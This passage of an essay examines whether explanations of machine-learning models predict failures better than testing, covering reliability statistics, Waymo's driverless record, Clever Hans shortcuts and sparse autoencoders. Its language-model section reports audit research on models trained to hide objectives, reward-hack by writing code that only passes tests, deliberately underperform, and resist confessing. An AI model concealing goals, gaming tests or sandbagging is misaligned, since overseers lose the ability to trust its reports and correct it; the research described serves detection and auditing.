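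Butler and Finelli also found that systems which receive inputs rarely are much easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for one failure falls to about 1.3 years. A model that reads scans is closer to such a system than to flight control software, because a computer can quickly run it on years of old scans. However, scans with known correct answers are scarce. They also noted that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

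Fixing each fault as it appears makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose developers did this. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure increased by a factor of 3.7, while total test time increased by a factor of almost 12. The frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which makes earlier test results less useful.

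Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believed before the test and updates it on the results. Suppose the observer starts out knowing nothing relevant and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. So an observer who is confident after such a short test that the system will last a million hours must have been nearly as confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that people could have good reasons for such confidence, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the test.

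*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### A good average on the road

The amount of testing needed for self-driving cars falls between that for mammograms and airliners. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. The 3/n rule gives the same result, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths,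 so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to make the same comparison for them.

Estimating the death rate itself requires far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate it to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Safer cars would have to be driven farther before that many deaths occurred, so cars ten times safer would need 88 billion miles.

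Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the first of these distances. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis by IIHS, covered about 50 million of the earlier driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

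These miles still don't establish that Waymo's death rate is below the human rate. A motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo and falling into the path of another car, according to *Data*, an Arizona news article. This death has to count because the human rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. One death raises the distance needed to establish a lower rate from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

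The average also hides differences between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

The most serious gap was on freeways. Waymo began driverless operation on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. The company paused freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

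California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

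Waymo's cars may well be much safer than human drivers overall, but no one could have foreseen these incidents from the 82% figure. Waymo calculated its human benchmark from non-freeway crashes. Crash counts on any road also leave out cars that drive past construction workers without hitting anyone. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece published nine days before the ban, complained that crash statistics omit cars that block ambulances or pass stopped school buses.

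Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is ready by using a "safety case", a structured argument that combines test results with an account of the system and how the company evaluated it. It uses crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked, and doesn't present the data as proof that the software is ready. The November incidents are therefore evidence about a much wider set of tests than the mileage alone, and those tests apparently didn't catch a weakness that the company had known about since spring.

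### When the cases in use are different

The 3/n bound applies only to new cases from the same source as the test cases. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 scans are of patients with metal implants, and the model reads all 3,000 correctly. The test has only 30 cases with implants, so the failure rate for these patients could be as high as about 10%. At an orthopaedic hospital where half the patients have implants, the overall failure rate could then be 5%, fifty times the 0.1% limit from the full test. If the test included no patients with implants, we could not calculate a limit for them from it.

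Littlewood and Strigini warned about distribution shift in ordinary software. They pointed out that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than others, and that nobody knew how to use its record at one site to predict its record at another. Engineers can test a bridge under more stress than it will meet, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 30. Software has no general equivalent, because a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that seems to lie between them.

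D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified when it could produce many different models with equally good test scores. In the car example, one network might learn to recognise wheels and another highways. Both could score 98%, and which one the developers get might depend on the random starting weights.

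D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in such random choices. The networks were about equally accurate at detecting diabetic eye disease in ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers found similar differences in models for other tasks, including language and medical records. More test cases of the usual kind would have given a tighter limit for each network, but would not have shown which networks would work well with the new camera. Retraining can cause the same problem, because the new network may match the old one on the test and differ from it elsewhere.

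However, D'Amour and colleagues found these differences by testing, without needing to explain any of the networks. To do so, they had to think of trying another camera.

A broader objection is that nobody can anticipate every case. Bau (2017), in *In Code We Trust?*, written eleven days after the NIPS debate, pointed out that an input of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰¹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most real inputs are much larger, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Bau concluded that people should be able to understand rules that govern a program's behaviour, so that they can anticipate what it will do in untested situations.

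The counting argument is weaker than it looks because the 3/n bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, just as a poll of 1,000 voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs are also noise that the system would never meet. A test's value depends on whether its sample resembles the inputs in use. Bau's second argument is that the resemblance won't last, because people change their technology, businesses and governments, and adversaries look for inputs that will defeat any new system. He accepted that tests are enough when the world doesn't change and there are few possible situations.

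Understandable rules would help with this only if they stayed true in the new situations. Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations for small networks that all passed the same tests, but this does not guarantee that the explanations would agree in other situations.

Language models complicate testing further because they can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Suppose a model gets 97% of an exam's questions right on a single try. A tester then asks each question five times and counts it as passed only if all five answers are right.

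If the model has a 97% chance of being right on each try, whatever the question, its score falls to about 86%. If it always fails the same few questions and always gets the rest right, its score stays at 97%. A tester can't tell these two cases apart from a single try, so one correct answer doesn't show that the model will give it again. For an agent that has to get the same step right hundreds of times, the stricter score is closer to what its user cares about.

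*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this kind of problem to a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on one occasion. Passing or failing a test once doesn't establish whether a model has the ability. The test's wording or required answer format may have caused a failure, for example.

Some models also now suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic thinks this makes the real-world behaviour of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model harder to predict.

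### Staged rollout, monitoring and retesting

People who favour testing can accept all these limits and still not ask for explanations. Developers can release a system to a few users first, monitor it, and retest it whenever the system or its surroundings change. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded that developers would need ways to demonstrate safety besides test driving, and that regulators should write rules that can change with the technology. They expected some uncertainty to remain regardless.

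Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of what staged rollout can achieve. Suppose a fleet has driven ten million miles without a serious incident, and we know nothing else about it. The chance of a first incident is 1 − 10/11, or about 9%, in the next million miles and 50% in the next ten million. However long its clean record, the fleet faces a 50% chance of an incident before it doubles its total mileage. Expanding in small steps gives the company more chances to stop after the first incident, but doesn't prevent it. This is acceptable if the first incident is likely to be a car in an empty construction zone, but much less acceptable if it could be a plane crash.

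Monitoring depends on collecting the right data. IIHS concluded that the current American system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Retesting after a fix can also require a large sample. Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every 200 construction closures. To show with 95% confidence that a fix has reduced this rate, the company needs 600 encounters without a failure, which may take a long time to accumulate in ordinary driving. It can stage closures on a test track or simulate them, but then the result depends on how closely these resemble real ones. Waymo's history suggests that verifying a fix is difficult. The company identified the problem from failures in spring, made corrections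 and resumed service, yet its cars drove into another closure four months later.

Streetsblog USA suggests testing directly for exceptional situations. A manufacturer would have to demonstrate that its car recognises when it is outside the conditions it can handle, does something safe by default, and lets people such as police officers intervene. Regulators wouldn't need to read all the software. This approach seems more practical than listing every situation in which the car might fail. But the car can also fail to recognise an unfamiliar situation, and its makers can test this only on situations they have thought of.

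Explanations don't show how often a model fails either. If we learn that a network recognises tumours by the shape of the tissue, we still don't know whether it misses one in ten or one in a thousand. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, support explanations for systems that have to be highly reliable, but they say that interpretability doesn't by itself make a model more reliable. They think it makes failures easier to detect and helps engineers trace the cause.

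If an explanation gives people a reason to expect good results to carry over to new conditions, the Bayesian calculation should include that reason in what the observer believes before the test. Littlewood and Strigini found several other sources of such confidence too weak to establish ultra-high reliability. For instance, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should still give it a 1 in 12 chance of failing on the next product. Even a proof, including one that uses knowledge of a model's internals, applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

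The same standard seems fair for explanations. How much confidence an explanation should add depends on how often explanations of its kind have correctly predicted where a model would fail.

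## Do explanations reveal when and where a model will fail?

People who think explanations can predict failures usually point to a few well-known cases where a model did well on its test set for a bad reason. Researchers often call such a model a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

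### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of the inputs. On another dataset, with 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

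A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The rule reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma usually received. A high score on held-out patients couldn't reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

In this famous case, the researchers found the fault in the readable model, not by explaining the neural network. Nobody observed the fault in the network. The researchers assumed that it had learned the same pattern because it had trained on the same data, and Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says they were "pretty sure" of it. The assumption seems reasonable, since logistic regression had learned the pattern too.

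The researchers rejected the network mainly because of faults they couldn't see. They knew several ways to deal with asthma, but not which other patterns might put patients at risk. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the predicted chance of death, g is a fixed function, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. With 46 inputs and 10 pairs, a doctor can look through all 56 plots. This model's area under the curve was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and more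 aggressively.

The old rule-based system had not learned any rule about chest pain. A readable model shows only what that model has learned, and a network trained on the same data may have learned more.

Like London, Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is a fault only for some uses. An insurer setting money aside for future care would want to know that asthmatic patients usually survive pneumonia, so the explanation alone didn't show that the pattern was a fault.

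### Horses, X-rays and models trained without labels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did explain the models they criticised in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both had excellent test accuracy, including on horses. The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that works backwards through the model to divide the output score among the inputs.

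The resulting heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had suggested where the classifier would fail, and these tests confirmed it. The deep network did not have this fault, as its answer hardly changed when the tag was removed.

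The deep network had a different fault. It had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by plain blue padding at the borders of the images. The researchers had added padding because the network accepted only square images, and the padding was plain blue when the photograph showed the sky. They had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only when they used a clustering algorithm to group the heatmaps by similarity, and saw that the network had several distinct ways of recognising aeroplanes. Looking at one heatmap at a time may therefore be a poor way to find unexpected faults.

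In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a COVID-19 detector the way other researchers had been building them, using 408 positive chest X-rays from an online collection and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The detector did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

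Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that show left and right, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. In a test of the markers, swapping them between positive and negative images moved the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

In this case, testing on outside data was enough to expose the failure, and the explanations then helped to identify the cause. The maps also often highlighted the shoulders, and moving the collarbone to the top of an image raised the predicted odds. This suggests that the network was using how staff had positioned the patient, which differed between positive and negative cases in the Spanish data as well. Some of the network's remaining performance on the outside data may therefore also have come from a shortcut, which the outside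 test could not reveal.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found similar faults in models trained without labels. Such a model typically learns to represent similar images in similar ways. Developers then build many small classifiers on top of it, and all of these classifiers may inherit the same fault. The researchers used a model of this kind, PubMedCLIP, to build a COVID-19 classifier from 2,597 X-rays from the American hospital and 535 from the online collection. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every hospital image correctly but flagged 40% of the negative images in the online collection as positive.

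One explanation method shows which parts of two images make the model treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 cases, it highlighted text printed on both images. Comparing error rates between the two image sources is just as good a way to find the group on which the model does worse, and takes less effort, but it only works if someone recorded where each image came from.

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a simple program that detects defective products by comparing photographs of them with photographs of sound ones. Its explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of resizing images, which smooths out such detail, the program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. This is probably the best example here of an explanation predicting a failure, because few testers would expect better image quality to cause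 one. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported Clever Hans behaviour, at least in some cases, in every defect or anomaly detector it studied.

### Do explanations expose a fault that nobody suspects?

Researchers can only publish faults they have noticed, so these cases can't show how often explanations miss a fault. To measure that, they need models with known faults.

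In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models by planting a spurious signal in one class of training images. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They also used stripes and blurred backgrounds as signals, and knee X-rays and dog photographs as datasets. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to the class it was planted in, and as sound if no signal switched more than 10%.

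The tests covered feature attributions, concept-based methods and training-point rankings. Concept-based methods measure how much the model relies on an idea the user supplies, such as "stripes". Training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

If a tester already suspected the tag, several methods worked. On the hand X-rays, attributions for tagged images had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with a map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical and anything above about 0.75 counts as high. The concept-based method also detected the tag and the stripes. The blur was hard to detect with these methods even when the tester knew about it. Attributions also often highlighted the tag in sound models that did not use it, which would cause false alarms.

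To simulate a tester who doesn't suspect the signal, the researchers compared explanations from faulty and sound models on images *without* the signal. They concluded that the methods couldn't reliably reveal the fault. The two models' maps did differ, though. For three of the four attribution methods, their similarity on the hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak. But a tester normally has only one model, so there is no second map to compare. Two sound models might also give different maps, and no map can highlight a signal that isn't in the image.

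The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
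|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-based (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept-based explanation rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning, which is right if "effective" means that people reject the model. Still, unwarned people who saw an attribution or a concept-based explanation gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one on a five-point scale, while people who saw no explanation gave both a median of 4. The explanations may therefore have raised some doubt, but medians on such a coarse scale are weak evidence. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting spurious correlations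 the user doesn't know about.

The famous cases still show that explanations can expose a fault if it appears in the examples people inspect and looks wrong to them. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a tag that nobody suspected, but it was visible in many of the pictures they explained, and they knew enough to find a highlighted corner strange. The COVID-19 researchers were already looking for signs of the source hospital. The asthma rule stood out to anyone who read it, because it was written in words and contradicted what doctors believed. In Adebayo and colleagues' hardest test, by contrast, the signal is absent from every image the tester looks at. The famous cases don't support the broader claim that someone who inspects a model's explanations and finds nothing wrong can be confident in the model.

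### Predicting failures without explanations

Explanations should be compared not only with the accuracy score but also with other ways to predict failures. Common ones are calibration, abstention, testing at a new site and searching for weak subgroups.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is right on only 70 of the 100 cases where its confidence is 90%, it is overconfident, and developers can measure this without any explanation. But they measure it on test cases, and a model that is calibrated on those may not be calibrated on other data. Suppose that 99% of the pictures with a source tag in the test set are horses, and the classifier gives each of them a 99% chance of being a horse. It is calibrated on those pictures. If a website then puts the same tag on all its pictures of cars, the classifier will mistake almost all of them for horses, still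 with 99% confidence.

Abstention uses the same confidence scores to pass uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a model makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases, and 45 of them are among the 100 cases where it is least confident. If people handle those 100, the model makes 15 errors in the other 900, so its error rate falls from 6% to 1.7%. This works well for blurred scans and borderline cases, but it doesn't catch the 15 errors the model made confidently. A check for unusual inputs might catch some of them, but it could easily miss the tagged Ferrari, since the classifier was trained on plenty of cars and tags.

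Testing at a new site can catch a confident error if the shortcut behind it stops working there, as many of the COVID-19 shortcuts did. It misses shortcuts that work at both sites, which may have included patient positioning. The asthma pattern would probably be missed too, because a second hospital would also send asthmatic patients to intensive care, and the model would predict their deaths accurately there as well.

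The fourth method is to search the test results for groups of cases with many errors. A program can form the groups from recorded details, such as hospital and age, or by clustering similar images. It could have found the 40% false alarm rate in Kauffmann and colleagues' data if someone had recorded the sources, or if the clusters happened to separate them. However, when a program checks many groups, some will look weak by chance. If a model is right 94% of the time in every group, and the program checks 1,000 separate groups of 50 cases, about nine groups will have eight or more errors, for an apparent accuracy of 84% or less. Developers therefore have to check any weak group on new cases. The search also can't find a fault that has not yet caused errors, such as reliance on the tag in horse pictures, because the tagged pictures look like an especially strong group.

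Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can tell the COVID-19 cases in a dataset from the others, any model trained on that dataset could use the shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Like concept-based explanations, it requires someone to suspect the shortcut first.

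The asthma pattern is the best argument for using explanations to predict failure, because all four of the common methods would probably miss it. A model that had learned the pattern could be confident, well calibrated, accurate at other hospitals and free of weak subgroups, and it would fail only when a hospital used it to send asthmatic patients home. A clinical trial might reveal the failure, but only by putting those patients at risk.

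Even so, the developers might not have needed to look inside the network. They could have taken real patients' records, changed the asthma entry from "no" to "yes", and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Testing each of the 46 inputs this way would take 46 quick experiments, and testing every pair would take another 1,035. A doctor reading the results would have spotted the problem with asthma and probably the one with chest pain. Under a loose definition, such a list of responses is an explanation. This kind of testing is much harder with photographs, because single pixels mean nothing to a doctor and nobody has a list of the things that might matter.

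### Searching language models for hidden faults

A large language model has even more possible faults, and it may behave differently during testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that behavioural safety measures can miss a model that deceives its testers. It also says that nobody yet knows whether current ways of studying a model's internals are good enough to catch what those measures miss.

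In 2025, Anthropic tested whether people could find a fault of this kind. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in how training scores answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who searched without knowing this found the hidden objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but not that explanations were responsible. The techniques in that research included purely behavioural ones, such as having the model write the *user's* next message, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide in its own replies. Four teams are also too few for a comparison. In a separate 2025 exercise, however, auditors who had access only to models' behaviour could not identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

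### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the hope for finding unsuspected faults in language models has rested on sparse autoencoders. When a language model reads a word, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the activations x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from z. In a simple version,

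z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vz + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses W, V, b and c to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and label it, for example as "mentions of living rooms". Ideally, an auditor could read the labels of the active features and notice something alarming without having suspected it.

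This depends on the model actually using the features, which is hard to check because nobody knows the true list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Another way to judge sparse autoencoders is by whether they help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the answer from the model's activations, using either the raw activations or sparse autoencoder features. For a fair comparison, they simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and picks the one that does best on validation data. Adding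 sparse autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. It also gave no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce or unbalanced.

The researchers also used eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language. Ordinary probes usually did better on these. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising early results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare against.

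Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests with tricks that were not in the training data. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new tricks. A probe using one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new tricks. The team moved its effort to other research, although it expected sparse autoencoders to remain useful for some things.

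One of those things is finding spurious correlations. The features quickly showed that the harmful and harmless requests in the team's dataset differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. Nobody had suspected this fault, so finding it was a small success of the kind the famous cases suggest is possible. But Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found it by simpler methods with more time.

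The success of linear probes is also limited evidence that explanations are useful, because a probe uses the model's internals without explaining them. Someone has to train the probe on labelled examples of a problem, so an auditor can use it to detect a known fault with very little computation, but not to discover which faults to look for.

### Internal and behavioural methods compared in 2026

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare the two approaches on the same hidden faults. They trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models to discourage them from confessing. An AI investigator then questioned each model using different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted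 an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools were behavioural. The most successful one used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type of model that was easiest to audit, but they made the investigator slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

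Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. A group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In tests on one of these models, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could see the sparse autoencoder features, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. However, two behavioural tools reached 15 of 16.

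The investigator sometimes failed to use the internal evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Its active features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator also misread behavioural evidence, and they think the problem may shrink as investigators become more capable. The investigator was a fairly small model, so the results may understate what a better one could do with the same internal tools. But on the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

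Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, asked more directly whether explanations help to predict what a model will do. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. Some models could state their true rule when asked, some had no training in explaining themselves, and some confidently stated a false rule. An AI system saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes together with the output of one explanation method, and predicted the model's decisions on 90 new cases. Its average accuracy was:

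| What the predictor used | No self-explanation | True self-explanation | False self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| And the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| And gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| And relevance patching, a related attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| And sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

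When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. When it gave a false explanation or none, attributions improved the predictions by about 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders didn't help. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. Attribution scores mostly depended on whether a piece of information affected the decision, while the results of most other methods depended on which piece of information it was, whether or not the rule used it.

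This result supports attributions more than the study by Adebayo and colleagues does, since the predictor was not given the rule in advance. But the setting is easier, with ten clearly named inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A purely behavioural method did nearly as well. It took a majority vote among many decision trees that fitted the ten decisions, and scored 77.1% for models without self-explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones. However, it relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real system wouldn't know.

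The benefit of attributions also depended on how many decisions the predictor could see. With only three, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points where the model's own explanation was false or missing, and this improvement shrank as the number of decisions grew. The explanation therefore partly substituted for extra test cases. Explanations would then be most useful where each case is rare or expensive, as with construction closures for driverless cars, and least useful for a model that developers can run on a million recorded examples overnight.

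## Do explanations help developers improve a model?

After an explanation shows developers where a model will fail, they still have to fix it. The explanation helps with that only if they notice a fault, learn its cause and have some way to remove it. People who say that explanations improve models often treat this as a single step.

Suppose a car classifier misses 30 of 100 cars photographed in fields, and the developer doesn't know why. The network might rely on highways to recognize cars, or the cars in fields might be muddier or farther from the camera. Then a heatmap highlights the road in ordinary photographs, and painting over the road makes the network miss the car. The developer now knows the cause but may still be unable to fix it. If nearly all her car photographs show a highway, a network trained to ignore the road might start relying on crash barriers instead.

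She could also skip the diagnosis, add 5,000 photographs of cars in fields and retrain. That might work whichever cause was the real one.

### Redesigning a network after looking inside it

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, improved a leading image network after looking at its features. A year earlier, Krizhevsky and colleagues had used this network to set a record on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The network's first layer slid filters across the photograph four pixels at a time. Each filter was 11 pixels wide and responded to a particular pattern.

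To see what a unit responded to, Zeiler and Fergus set all the other activations in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. The first-layer filters picked up mostly very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too sparsely, which they attributed to the four-pixel step between filter positions in the first layer. They therefore made the first-layer filters seven pixels wide and shortened the step to two pixels.

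They measured top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. On 50,000 validation photographs, their copy of the original network had an error of 18.1% and the new network had 16.5%, or about 800 fewer mistakes.

The explanation accounts for only part of the 1.6-point improvement. The new network also had connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers that the original lacked because it was split across two graphics cards. Some changes that required no insight helped about as much. Krizhevsky and colleagues had reduced their error from 18.2% to 16.4% by averaging five copies of the network, and Zeiler and Fergus reduced theirs to 16.0% by enlarging the middle layers.

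Trying several filter sizes and steps without looking at any pictures might have led to the same design, but nobody ran that comparison. Each network took about 12 days to train on a single graphics card, so ten such attempts would have taken about four months on that card. The pictures may have been most useful for choosing which experiment to run.

### Training a network to ignore the wrong inputs

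If developers know which inputs a network should ignore, they can build this into the training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by penalising the network's gradients. An expert first fills in a table A, where Aₙⱼ is 1 if input j should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

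The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to that class. The gradient in the middle term measures how much the log probabilities change when input j changes slightly. Multiplying by A keeps only the inputs the expert marked, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. The last term discourages large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the middle and last terms count.

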